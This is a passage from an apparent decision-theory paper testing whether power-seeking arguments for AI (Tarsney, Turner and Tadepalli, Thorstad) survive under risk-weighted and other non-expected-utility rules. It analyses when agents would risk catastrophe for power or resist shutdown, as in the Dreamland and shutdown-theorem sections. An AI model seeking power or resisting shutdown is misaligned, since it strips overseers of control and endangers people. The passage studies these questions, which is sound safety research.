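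Strict convergence also requires a positive probability that the agent prefers one of the added lotteries to everything in the smaller set. Under expected utility, this follows from the separating hyperplane theorem, which says that some flat boundary separates a convex set from a point outside it. Using the boundary's coefficients as utilities gives the added lottery a higher expected utility than every lottery in the smaller set. This step relies on linearity and can fail for a cautious agent.

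Suppose one position offers lotteries A and B over three outcomes, and another position offers C as well.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

C is slightly off the line of mixtures between A and B. The mixture that gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.36 gives outcomes 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.396 and 0.244. If the three outcomes have utilities 0.6, 0 and 1, then A, B and all their mixtures have an expected utility of 0.46, while C has 0.466. An expected utility maximizer with these utilities therefore does better with the larger set.

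With r(p) = p², the same utilities give A an REU of 0.298, B 0.214 and C 0.248, so the agent chooses A. No utilities make C this agent's favourite. For four of the six possible rankings of the outcomes, either A or B stochastically dominates C. For the other two, the REU of each lottery changes linearly with where the middle outcome's utility falls between the worst and the best, and C's line is always below the higher of the other two. The agent can't do better by randomizing, because under a convex risk function the REU of a mixture is never above the average of its parts. Agents with r(p) = p² are therefore always indifferent between the two positions, and strict convergence fails.

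Strict convergence returns if the population includes some nearly risk-neutral agents. If r(p) differs from p by less than 0.003 everywhere, an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 has REUs that differ from expected utilities by less than 0.003. With utilities 0.6, 0 and 1, C is worth more than 0.463 and everything in the smaller set is worth less than that. The same is true of slightly different utilities. So inclusion is strictly convergent if desires and risk functions are independent and there is a positive probability of risk functions arbitrarily close to r(p) = p. The random curves through sorted points meet the second condition, however few points they use.

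Bold agents are also enough, even if none is close to neutral. Some utilities give C a higher expected utility than anything in the smaller set. When outcomes are ranked by these utilities, no lottery in the smaller set is at least as likely as C to reach every level, since its expected utility would then be at least C's. Each lottery also has a list of decision weights, one for each step between outcomes. If r is concave, mixing two lotteries produces weights at least as high as the average of theirs. The lists that the smaller set can match or exceed therefore form a convex set, and C's list lies outside it. The hyperplane theorem then gives step sizes, and hence utilities, for which C is the agent's favourite. For example, if r is the dual of p² and the utilities are 0.74, 0 and 1, C is worth about 0.741 and the best mixture of A and B about 0.735.

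An even mix of p² and its dual therefore has strict convergence, although all its cautious agents are indifferent in this example.

### When the larger set leaves room on every side

Interiority is more demanding, because the larger set must contain every lottery within some small distance of each lottery in the smaller set. Tarsney's proof requires the larger set to extend past each lottery in the smaller set in every direction in the space of lotteries, which is possible only if each of those lotteries gives every outcome some chance. Otherwise an agent might already be able to get its favourite outcome for certain, and more power would not help it.

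Suppose we move a small probability δ from the worst outcome to the best in the agent's favourite lottery from the smaller set. The larger set contains the resulting lottery, which stochastically dominates the original because the chance of reaching each level above the worst rises by δ. If q was the original chance of reaching at least the top of a given step in utility, the weight on that step rises from r(q) to r(q+δ). The total gain in REU is the sum of r(q+δ) − r(q) times the size of each step. This gain is positive whenever r is strictly increasing and the agent isn't indifferent among all the outcomes.

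So every resolute agent with a strictly increasing risk function chooses the more powerful position, and absolute convergence still holds in any mixture of such agents. Suppose one position offers only an equal chance of each of three outcomes, and another also lets the agent move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. For an agent that values the outcomes at 0, ½ and 1, the extra control raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. With the risk function r(p) = p², it raises the risk-weighted value from about 0.28 to 0.39.

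An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome gains nothing here, because that outcome still has a 23 percent chance. The agent is indifferent and tosses a coin, so convergence isn't strict. The same is true of an agent that averages the worst tenth of its prospects, as some risk-sensitive learning systems do, because the worst outcome still makes up that whole tenth.

### Power over different outcomes

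Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the possibilities left by one choice rarely include all those left by another. Tarsney's permuted rankings therefore don't depend on which outcomes the agent can influence. In Gallow's prize game, for example, taking today's prize gives one certain outcome, while waiting gives access to four others, each a relabelled copy of the first.

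Tarsney argues for weak convergence on the grounds that, with permutation symmetry, a set and its relabelled copy are equally likely to contain the better lottery. This is true if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, but it can fail if three or more outcomes rotate. For example, rotating the probabilities in the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by one place gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Suppose one outcome, picked at random, has utility 1 and the others have 0. The original is better only if outcome 1 is the good one, so agents choose it a third of the time and the copy two thirds of the time. This distribution of utilities leaves out most regions, but distributions that satisfy Tarsney's conditions can come as close to it as we like. Propositions 3 and 4 should therefore cover only relabellings made of swaps.

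With that restriction, weak convergence extends to REU. If we swap the same outcomes in a lottery and in the agent's utilities, the lottery's REU stays the same, because outcomes affect REU only through their probabilities and utilities. If the distribution of utilities is also permutation-symmetric among agents with a given risk function, a set and its swapped copy are equally likely to be chosen.

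Tarsney's example of why permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent also applies here. One position offers the probabilities (½, ⅓, ⅙). The other offers (⅓, ½, ⅙), which swaps the first two probabilities, and also (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). Whatever its attitude to risk, an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first position, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The extra lottery makes the second position more appealing only to agents that would have chosen it anyway.

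Tarsney's proof for permuted interiority starts from a separating hyperplane, but a different argument does not rely on linearity. Let S be the smaller set, S′ its swapped copy, and L a larger set with S′ in its interior. We pair each assignment of utilities with the one we get by making the same swaps. Under at least one assignment in each pair, S′ is at least as good as S. Since L is strictly better than S′, the agent then chooses L. The agent therefore chooses L with probability at least one half.

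To get more than half, consider an agent that gives the outcomes in each swapped pair equal utility but isn't indifferent among all the outcomes. For that agent, S and S′ are equally good, so L is strictly better than both. An agent with nearly the same utilities also chooses L, and so does the agent it is paired with. Such agents have positive probability, so strict convergence holds for every strictly increasing r.

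### Two kinds of power that can't be ranked

Tarsney shows in Proposition 5 that no measure of power can both rank every position and predict the choices of random agents under all of his distributions. This includes a measure he considers, which averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give to that set.

His example has three outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate one of them and face an even chance of the other two. The other position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 60 percent, with 20 percent for each of the others. The averaging measure gives the power to eliminate a score of about 0.69 and the power to promote a score of 0.65, but which one agents choose depends on their desires. An agent that is easy to please, with one bad outcome and two equally good ones, can guarantee a good outcome by eliminating the bad one, whereas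 promoting leaves a 20 percent risk of the bad one. An agent that is hard to please, with only one good outcome, can get it with probability 60 percent by promoting but only 50 percent by eliminating.

Both comparisons are between probabilities of getting something good, so every strictly increasing risk function agrees with them and the incompleteness result survives. Attitudes to risk also create disagreement within a single distribution of desires. Suppose the three utilities are independent and uniform, and let m be the middle outcome's position on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Eliminating the worst outcome is worth m + r(0.5)(1−m), and promoting the best is worth r(0.8)m + r(0.6)(1−m). The value of m is itself uniform between 0 and 1, so we can calculate how often elimination wins:

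| Agents | Probability of choosing the power to eliminate |
|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | 0.77 |
| Expected utility | 0.67 |
| Dual of p² | 0.31 |

Because cautious agents mostly want protection from the worst outcomes and bold ones mostly want a better chance of the best, knowing the distribution of desires is not enough to predict which kind of power a random agent will prefer.

### Lotteries a sophisticated agent can't reach

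Tarsney counts a lottery as available if some strategy would produce it, but a sophisticated REU agent may foresee that it won't follow that strategy. This is why, in the coin example, the agent with r(p) = p² would rather have the gamble alone than a set that also includes the sure thing.

An agent can prefer the smaller set even when interiority holds. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the game ends before the coin toss. If it does, the agent gets one of the outcomes at random in the position without the sure thing, and picks any outcome it likes in the other position. The larger set now extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. But a choice that arises so rarely adds almost nothing to the position's value, so the agent still prefers the smaller set. Absolute convergence therefore fails for sophisticated agents that can't bind themselves.

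A weaker tendency can remain, because such conflicts arose in few of the random draws calculated earlier.

### Counting the ways to retarget a choice

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reach similar conclusions with less reliance on expected utility. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can reach either an apple or a cherry if he goes right. The table gives the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

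| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Utility maximizer | Utility minimizer | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Cherry | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Apple | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple | Cherry | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple | Dies | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry | Apple | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry | Dies | 100% |

The maximizer survives in four cases out of six, and so does the minimizer, which seeks the lowest utility. The satisficer is never more likely to die than to survive. Whenever the utilities lead the maximizer to the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's leads it to the apple instead, and swapping it with the cherry's leads it to the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing a parameter in this way redirects its choices.

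Their general theorem covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available lotteries. REU isn't such a rule, because two lotteries with the same expected utility can have different REUs. However, the lemmas behind the theorem require only that relabelling the outcomes relabels the choices in the same way, and that adding lotteries to a set doesn't lower the probability that the agent chooses from it. REU has both properties for a resolute agent.

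Suppose we can relabel the outcomes so that the full set of options stays the same but one part of it, A, becomes part of another part, B. If we relabel an agent's utilities in the same way, an agent that chose from A will now choose from the copy of A in B. Permutation symmetry makes the two agents equally likely. So if B contains n copies of A that don't overlap, agents are at least n times as likely to choose from B as from A. This is true for each risk function separately, and so for any mixture of risk functions, including one weighted heavily toward cautious ones.

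The permutation symmetry must hold among agents with the same risk function, not just across the whole population. Suppose the options are a coin flip between outcomes 1 and 2 and a coin flip between outcomes 3 and 4. If agents are cautious when the gap in value between 1 and 2 is larger than the gap between 3 and 4, and bold otherwise, their attitudes to risk always favour the second flip. They choose it more than half the time, even if their desires considered alone are symmetric. Each agent must also apply the same risk function to all outcomes, because an agent that is cautious only about its health, for example, doesn't treat outcomes as interchangeable.

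The relabelled copies matter too, because having more options isn't enough. Suppose an agent can either take outcome 1 for certain or have a choice between two gambles. One gamble gives outcome 2 with probability 0.3 and outcome 3 with probability 0.7, and the other reverses these probabilities. Neither gamble is a relabelled copy of a certain outcome. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, expected utility maximizers choose the pair of gambles 57 percent of the time. Agents with r(p) = p² choose it slightly less than half the time, and agents that consider only the worst outcome choose it a third of the time.

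It is also hard to decide what counts as an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the parameters we permute are values for first moves, most permutations favour dying, because four of the five moves lead to it. If they are values for the situations the agent could reach later, most permutations favour survival, because it leads to many more of those situations. The counting argument therefore gives opposite predictions depending on whether the desires concern moves or later situations, and a risk function doesn't specify which.

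### How much risk power is worth

Tarsney points out that an agent that prefers a more powerful position may run a risk to reach it. For example, suppose an agent can either take a sure 0.6 or try for a position from which it could get a sure 0.9, but the attempt has a probability p of failing and leaving it with 0. Trying is worth 0.9 × r(1−p), so the agent tries if r(1−p) is greater than ⅔.

| Agents | Largest acceptable risk of getting 0 |
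|---|---|
| Worst outcome only | 0 |
| r(p) = p¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.18 |
| Expected utility | 0.33 |
| Dual of p² | 0.58 |

At a risk of 25 percent, every expected utility maximizer with these desires would try. In a population split evenly between agents with the risk function p² and agents with its dual, only the bold half would. At 50 percent, the bold half would still try, but no expected utility maximizer would.

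These differences disappear if the agent has a single goal that it either achieves or doesn't. Suppose 0.6 and 0.9 are its chances of success in the two positions, with success worth 1 and failure 0. Trying then succeeds with probability 0.9(1−p), and an agent with any strictly increasing risk function prefers to try when this exceeds 0.6, which again means p is below ⅓. Such an agent maximizes its chance of success, so an REU theorist and an expected utility theorist make the same predictions about it. Bostrom's talk of raising the chances of realizing a goal fits this kind of agent best.

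Tarsney leaves open how often random agents would seek power when success is unlikely and failure costly. We can answer this in a simple case. Let the utilities of all outcomes be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent can take one sure outcome or try for near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any of a very large number of outcomes. The best of these is worth almost 1. If success has probability s and failure leads to an outcome worth d, trying is worth d + r(s)(1−d). Since the sure outcome's utility is uniform between 0 and 1, this is also the probability that the agent prefers to try. If failure leads to an ordinary random outcome, that probability averages ½ + ½r(s). If failure always leads to the worst possible outcome, d is 0 and the probability is r(s).

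| Chance of success | Result of failure | r(p) = p² | Expected utility | Dual of p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Random outcome | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 50% | Worst possible | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | Random outcome | 50.5% | 55% | 59.5% |
| 10% | Worst possible | 1% | 10% | 19% |

If failure is no worse on average than not trying, random agents tend to try even when they will probably fail. But few try when success is unlikely if failure is the worst possible outcome.

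An even mix of p² and its dual gives the same percentages as expected utility here, because the two functions add up to 2p. Stronger attitudes don't cancel in this way. With an even mix of p¹⁰ and its dual, and the worst possible result for failure, about 33 percent of agents would try at a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 10 percent of expected utility maximizers. The share of cautious agents who try can't fall below zero, so it can't fully offset the increase among bold agents. At a 90 percent chance of success, the mix lowers the share that tries from 90 percent to about 67 percent.

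### Whether this is the kind of power that leads to catastrophe

An agent could be willing to take risks for power without wanting to harm anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a general tendency to pursue power would not be enough to justify fears of catastrophe. Many agents would have to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

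Thorstad mainly criticises a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which Turner and Tadepalli generalize. According to the theorem, most reward functions favour keeping options open, so agents will tend to avoid being shut down. Thorstad replies that an agent with power in this sense is only in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Resistance to shutdown would make a dangerous agent hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why an agent would be dangerous.

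This criticism applies to the REU results too, since they use a similar notion of power. If an agent values a world where it has disempowered humanity at 0.3 and can get 0.6 for certain, no risk function makes it choose that world. But attitudes to risk add a way for catastrophe to happen that doesn't depend on the agent being indifferent to it. If the outcome worth 0 in the price-of-power example is a catastrophe that the agent itself regards as the worst possible result, the agent with the dual of p² would still accept a 58 percent chance of it. This agent isn't trying to disempower humanity, so the example doesn't support the claim that Thorstad disputes, but the agent could still cause a disaster while pursuing something else.

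Thorstad also objects to the counting argument. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting various numbers of sheep, which an agent can move between but never leave. The counting argument then implies that most agents should want to enter. In a simplified version where outcomes are certain, if staying on gives access to nine outcomes and shutdown leads to one, agents choose shutdown 10 percent of the time. If we split shutdown into 91 dream states that the agent can choose between, agents enter Dreamland 91 percent of the time.

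If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix. If it's wrong because a capable agent would regard the dream states as much the same, then counting outcomes isn't a reliable way to predict whether agents resist shutdown. Attitudes to risk don't affect this dilemma, because the agent can choose any of these states for certain, but they matter if chance assigns the dream state. Expected utility maximizers then enter less than 1 percent of the time, while agents that look only at the best outcome still enter 91 percent of the time, because they treat the possibility of a wonderful dream as if they could choose it.

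Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its utilities. In his example, he would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping his values for the two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, most permutations of an AI system's values might favour resisting shutdown even if its training was very unlikely to produce any of those permutations.

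Tarsney accepts much of this. He doesn't claim that the final goals of actual AI systems will be anything like randomly generated, and he presents his results as partial support for one premise in the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad is optimistic about training, partly because GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. That is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do as an agent. But his objection to permutations doesn't depend on it, and it applies to risk functions as well. Every cautious agent has an equally bold mirror image, but it doesn't follow that the process that produced the cautious agent could easily have produced the bold one.

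## Maximin, weighted utility and other decision rules

An agent can be cautious or bold without having a risk function. Economists and philosophers have proposed many other alternatives to expected utility, and an unknown agent might follow any of them. Most of the earlier proofs rely on only a few properties of the agent's decision rule, so checking each rule for those properties shows which results carry over. The rules below come from the literature, but the calculations with random desires are new.

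The example throughout is a gamble that gives 0 with probability ¼, 40 with probability ½ and 100 with probability ¼. Its expected utility is 45, and its REU with r(p) = p² is 26.25.

### Looking only at the extremes

Maximin ranks acts by their worst possible outcome and maximax by their best, so the example is worth 0 under the first rule and 100 under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces both as rules for complete ignorance, when the agent has no information about which state of the world is the real one. The Hurwicz criterion averages the two:

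H = (1 − α) × worst + α × best

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's optimism. With α = 0.3 the example is worth 30, and would still be worth 30 if the middle outcome were 90 instead of 40.

All three rules fit the REU formula if we allow a flat risk function, with r(p) = α for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Buchak excludes flat functions because improvements in the middle outcomes would then not affect a gamble's value.

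### Easwaran's infinite weights

Easwaran shows how an agent can put the worst outcome first without ignoring the others. List an act's outcomes from best to worst, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting the i-th best or better. The weight on the i-th outcome is

R(Pᵢ) − R(Pᵢ₋₁), with P₀ = 0

where R is strictly increasing. If R runs between two finite numbers, this adds nothing to REU, because we can rescale R to run from 0 to 1 without changing any choice. But R can also go to infinity. With R(p) = −ln(1−p), the worst outcome has infinite weight and every other outcome has a finite, positive weight. The agent compares the worst outcomes of two acts first. If these are equal, it sets their shared value to 0 and compares the weighted sums of the rest.

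Easwaran compares a coin flip between 2 and 0 with a gamble that gives 2, x or 0 with probability ⅓ each. An expected utility maximizer is indifferent between them when x = 1, and a maximin agent is indifferent whatever x is. An agent with R(p) = −ln(1−p) is indifferent when x is about 0.83, and one with R(p) = tan(πp/2) is indifferent when x is about 0.73. Two agents can therefore both give priority to the worst outcome and still differ in how cautious they are about the other outcomes.

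The mirror image of −ln(1−p) is ln p, which gives infinite weight to the best outcome. An agent with this function is indifferent at x = 1.17, as far above 1 as 0.83 is below it. (Easwaran gives 1.268 for ln p, but that figure belongs to the mirror image of the tangent function.) The function R(p) = tan(πp) puts infinite weight on the median outcome. An agent with this function compares the medians of two acts first, so it prefers a 51 percent chance of 60, and otherwise 0, to a sure 59.

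These rules differ from leximin, which ranks two gambles by the worst outcome on which they differ. Leximin ignores the size of the differences, and no real-valued R reproduces it. Easwaran's agents respond to size, and for any choice between two gambles with finitely many outcomes, some ordinary REU agent with a large enough finite weight would choose the same way. This is why he regards them as extreme cases of Buchak's theory when the infinite weight is at one end. They violate two of her axioms, which are there to keep every weight finite.

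For agents with random desires, putting infinite weight on the worst outcome differs from maximin only when two acts have equally bad worst outcomes. Such ties almost never occur in grand-world decisions, so the earlier figures for worst-case agents apply to both rules there, but they occur often in small worlds. In the earlier example of extra control, an agent faced an equal chance of outcomes worth 0, ½ and 1 and could gain the ability to move 10 percentage points of probability between them. The maximin agent was indifferent to this control. An agent with R(p) = −ln(1−p), which puts infinite weight on the worst outcome, takes it because it raises the value of the agent's position from about 0.75 to 1.01.

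### Weights that depend on how good the outcome is

REU lets an outcome's weight depend on its rank. Weighted-linear utility lets it depend on the outcome's utility:

WLU = [w(u₁)p₁u₁ + … + w(uₙ)pₙuₙ] / [w(u₁)p₁ + … + w(uₙ)pₙ]

If w falls as utility rises, the agent is cautious. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* uses the example weight 1/(1 + x^(1/4)), where x is the payoff. If payoffs are utilities, the outcomes 0, 40 and 100 get weights of 1, 0.285 and 0.240, and the example gamble is worth 25.9.

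In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) defend this rule partly because it allows an agent to treat gambles over loose change differently from gambles over millions of dollars. With the fourth-root weight, a coin flip between 0 and a prize of 1 is worth a third of the prize. The flip is worth a quarter of the prize when the prize is 16, and a twelfth when it is 10,000. An agent with r(p) = p² and linear utility values all three flips at a quarter of the prize. Some of the language models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested gave up a larger share of the average payoff as the stakes grew, which a weighted-linear agent could also do.

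Stakes-sensitivity makes the random draw harder to specify. Unlike an REU agent, a weighted-linear agent may choose differently if we double all its desires or add a constant to them, so we have to decide how the weights relate to μ and σ.

The weights also can't fall too steeply as utility rises. With w(u) = 1/(1+u)², a coin flip between 0 and 1 has a value of 0.2, but a coin flip between 0 and 10 has a value of only 0.08. The larger prize gets so little weight that improving it makes the gamble worse. The fourth-root weight avoids this problem.

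### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Allais thought that people care about how widely a gamble's outcomes are dispersed as well as about its average. He proposed adding terms for the standard deviation and the skewness to the expected utility. The simplest version keeps only the first:

V = expected utility − k × standard deviation

The example has a standard deviation of 35.7, so with k = ½ it is worth 27.1.

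If a gamble has only two outcomes and the better one has probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)) times the gap between them. The agent therefore gives the better outcome a weight of

p − k√(p(1−p))

For a coin flip and k = ½, the weight is ¼, the same as under r(p) = p². Such an agent would prefer a sure world to a coin flip between two others about 59 percent of the time. But at p = 0.1 the weight is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. A 10 percent chance of 100, and otherwise 0, is worth −5, so the agent prefers 0 for certain. The gamble stochastically dominates the sure thing, because it can't turn out worse than 0 and may turn out better. The agent rejects all such gambles when the chance of winning is below 20 percent. For any positive k, the threshold is k²/(1+k²), so even a small penalty makes the agent reject some gambles that dominate the sure thing.

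This agent might turn down an attempt at power that can't leave it worse off. Suppose an attempt has a 10 percent chance of a much better outcome, and failure leaves the agent where it would have been anyway. An agent with any strictly increasing risk function makes the attempt, but an agent with k = ½ doesn't.

The penalty also undermines the earlier dominance argument that extra control always helps an agent if it lets the agent shift the probabilities slightly in any direction. That argument moved a little probability from the worst outcome to the best, which this agent may consider worse. The conclusion still holds, because the agent can instead move probability from both the best and the worst outcome to one in between, in proportions that keep the average utility the same. This reduces the spread, so the agent gains. An agent that likes spread makes the opposite move. Both moves require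 only three outcomes with different utilities, each with some chance of happening.

### The curve people seem to use

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and a series of sure amounts. To describe how the students weighted chances of gains, they fitted the curve

r(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and found a median γ of 0.61. The curve has an inverted S shape, which gives a 5 percent chance a weight of 0.13 and a 95 percent chance a weight of 0.79. Used as a risk function, it values the example gamble at 0.568 × 40 + 0.291 × 60 = 40.2.

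At p = ½ the formula gives a weight of 2^(1 − γ − 1/γ), which is 0.42 for γ = 0.61. The formula for a sure act against a coin flip then implies that agents with this risk function and normally sampled desires choose the sure world about 52.9 percent of the time. The earlier figure of about 55 percent came from the same experiments, but under the assumption that people value every dollar equally. In the fitted model, part of their caution comes from curved utility, with a median exponent of 0.88. Together, the curved utility and the weight of 0.42 predict a price of about $37 for an even chance of $100, close to the observed median of $36.

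The bias toward the sure world is even smaller when the gamble is lopsided. If the gamble gives one world a 10 percent chance and the other 90 percent, the agent chooses the sure world 51.7 percent of the time.

No value of γ produces the mirror image of this curve. The mirror image of a curve with r(½) = 0.42 has r(½) = 0.58, but γ + 1/γ is always at least 2, so r(½) is at most ½. A population drawn entirely from this family therefore leans toward the sure act unless every member maximizes expected utility.

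Full prospect theory can restore the balance because it treats losses separately. It measures each outcome from a reference point, then weights a gain by the chance of doing at least that well and a loss by the chance of doing at least that badly. If the reference point is μ and the agent uses the same curve for gains and losses, reversing all its desires around μ exactly reverses its ranking of acts, so pairwise neutrality holds even if everyone has γ = 0.61. The data come close to this. All 25 students gave an even chance less than half the weight for both gains and losses, whereas under a single risk function, a low weight for one would require a high weight for the other.

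But Tversky and Kahneman also found that losses counted about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. If agents multiply every shortfall below μ by 2.25, the sure world beats the coin flip about 53 percent of the time, which matches the first figure only by coincidence. The calculation also depends on putting the reference point at μ, and an agent that regarded almost every world as a loss would behave quite differently.

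### Four properties

The table lists the four properties that matter most to the earlier results. Its last row gives the result that relies on each.

| Rule | Depends only on utilities and their probabilities | Strictly respects stochastic dominance | Mirror image is in the same family | Indifferent to mixing equally good lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes (itself) | Yes |
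| REU, r strictly increasing | Yes | Yes | Yes (the dual of r) | Only if r(p) = p |
| Maximin and maximax | Yes | No | Yes (each mirrors the other) | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | No | Yes (α becomes 1 − α) | Yes |
| Easwaran's infinite weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted-linear utility | Yes, if weights depend on utility | Yes, if weights don't change too steeply | Yes (weights reflected around μ) | Yes |
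| Penalty for spread | Yes | No | Yes (k becomes −k) | No |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve as r | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Result that relies on it* | *Counting arguments for power* | *Dominance argument for extra control* | *Even odds between two acts* | *No gain from tossing a coin* |

The counting arguments survive best, because relabelling the outcomes relabels the choices of every agent in the table, as it did for satisficers.

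If an option is certain to lead to a particular world, each rule also assigns the option that world's utility. Gallow's results about waiting for a better prize and keeping one's desires therefore still hold when every outcome is certain.

The benefit of extra control depends more on the decision rule. A Hurwicz agent gains only if the extra control can raise its worst or best possible outcome, for instance by ruling out the worst. If every outcome is possible with or without the extra control, Hurwicz, maximin and maximax agents are all indifferent to it, however much it improves their odds. Weighted-linear agents with gently sloping weights always gain.

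The third column shows how to build a balanced population for each rule. For instance, we could draw α from a distribution symmetric around ½, or make k and −k equally likely. Random agents are then as likely to prefer one act as another, provided the rule ranks the acts and ties are broken evenly. The mirror image of Tversky and Kahneman's curve is not in the same family, so it has to be added separately.

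Whether agents with a given rule tend to leave less to chance depends on how strong their attitudes to risk are, as it did with REU, so these properties don't determine it. A Hurwicz agent with α = ½ is its own mirror image and treats a coin flip as an expected utility maximizer does, so it chooses a sure act over two coin flips with the same probability as that maximizer, 0.366. An agent with α = 0.3 is more cautious and prefers a sure world to a single flip about 57 percent of the time.

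### Tossing a coin to decide

An expected utility maximizer that finds two lotteries equally good doesn't mind tossing a coin to choose between them, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts. For the same reason, no mixture is better than the best of its parts, so the agent never needs to toss a coin.

For an agent with r(p) = p², a coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth 25, the same as a sure 25. If the agent tosses another coin to choose between them, it faces a ¼ chance of 0, a ½ chance of 25 and a ¼ chance of 100. That gamble is worth 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = 18.75, so the agent prefers to pick one option directly. A bold agent with the dual function values the flip at 75. If the alternative is a sure 75, tossing a coin between the two is worth 0.9375 × 75 + 0.4375 × 25 = 81.25, so the agent strictly prefers to randomize.

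The reason is that mixing two lotteries averages their chances of reaching each level of utility. The weight on an average of two chances is at most the average of their weights if r is convex, and at least that average if r is concave. If r is an inverse-S curve, the weight can be higher or lower than that average, depending on the chances. With γ = 0.61, an agent avoids mixing a coin flip for 100 with the sure amount it finds equally good, about 42. But it prefers to mix a 10 percent chance of 100 with its sure equivalent, about 18.6, because the mixture is worth about 19.0.

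Hurwicz agents are indifferent for another reason. If such an agent values two lotteries equally and one has a worse worst outcome, that lottery must also have a better best outcome. A mixture of the two therefore has the same best and worst outcomes as the wider lottery, and so the same value.

With random desires, bold agents would often want to randomize. Suppose an agent whose risk function is the dual of p² chooses between a sure world and a coin flip between two others, with all three values drawn independently from one symmetric distribution. In one sixth of draws, the sure world's value lies in the upper half of the interval between the flip's two worlds, and the agent strictly prefers some mixture of the sure world and the flip to either alone. In another third, the sure world is the best of the three and the agent takes it. In the remaining half, it takes the flip.

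However, an agent benefits from a mixture only if it follows the result of its coin. Suppose the flip's worlds are worth 0 and 1 and the sure world is worth 0.8. The best mixture chooses the flip 40 percent of the time and is worth 0.84. But when the coin selects the flip, the agent faces an option worth 0.75 and can still take the sure 0.8 instead. A resolute agent accepts the flip anyway, while a sophisticated one foresees that it would take the sure world, so tossing the coin gains it nothing unless it can bind itself to the result. Being able to randomize therefore adds power mainly for bold agents that keep to their plans. This conclusion also assumes small worlds. If the agent cares about having tossed a coin, randomizing leads to new worlds with values of their own.

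Williamson and Bottomley think a rational agent should be indifferent to randomizing between options it finds equally good, a condition they call Betweenness. REU violates Betweenness, which is their other main reason for preferring weighted-linear utility. I find this objection more persuasive against bold agents than cautious ones, because a cautious agent that dislikes mixtures can choose one of the options and lose nothing.

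Violations of Betweenness are widespread in experiments, according to *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994), though less systematic when people see the mixture as two separate stages of chance. But a more recent reanalysis, *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries*, argues that gambles with two outcomes can't show whether people weight outcomes by rank. For such gambles, the inverted S is numerically almost indistinguishable from a pattern that Betweenness allows. Tversky and Kahneman fitted their curve to gambles with two outcomes, so it is a less reliable guide to how people treat more complicated ones.

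### Agents without precise probabilities

All of these calculations give the agent a definite probability for each world, but sometimes the evidence doesn't support one. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

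No risk function can account for both preferences. Suppose the agent assigns a probability to each colour and has a strictly increasing risk function r. If it prefers red to black, black's probability must be below ⅓. If it prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", yellow's probability must also be below ⅓. But black and yellow have a combined probability of ⅔, so they can't both be below ⅓. The agent is cautious about not knowing the chances, and r applies only once the chances are given.

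One alternative, Γ-maximin, gives the agent a set of probability functions and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. It values the bet on red at ⅓ of the prize, the bet on black at 0, the bet on "red or yellow" at ⅓ and the bet on "black or yellow" at ⅔, which matches the usual preferences. Other versions average the lowest and highest expected utilities, as the Hurwicz criterion does with outcomes. Choquet expected utility keeps the REU formula but replaces r(p) with a number v(E) for each event E, which need not depend on a probability. In the *Encyclopedia*'s illustration, black and yellow each get ⅑ but "black or yellow" gets ⅔.

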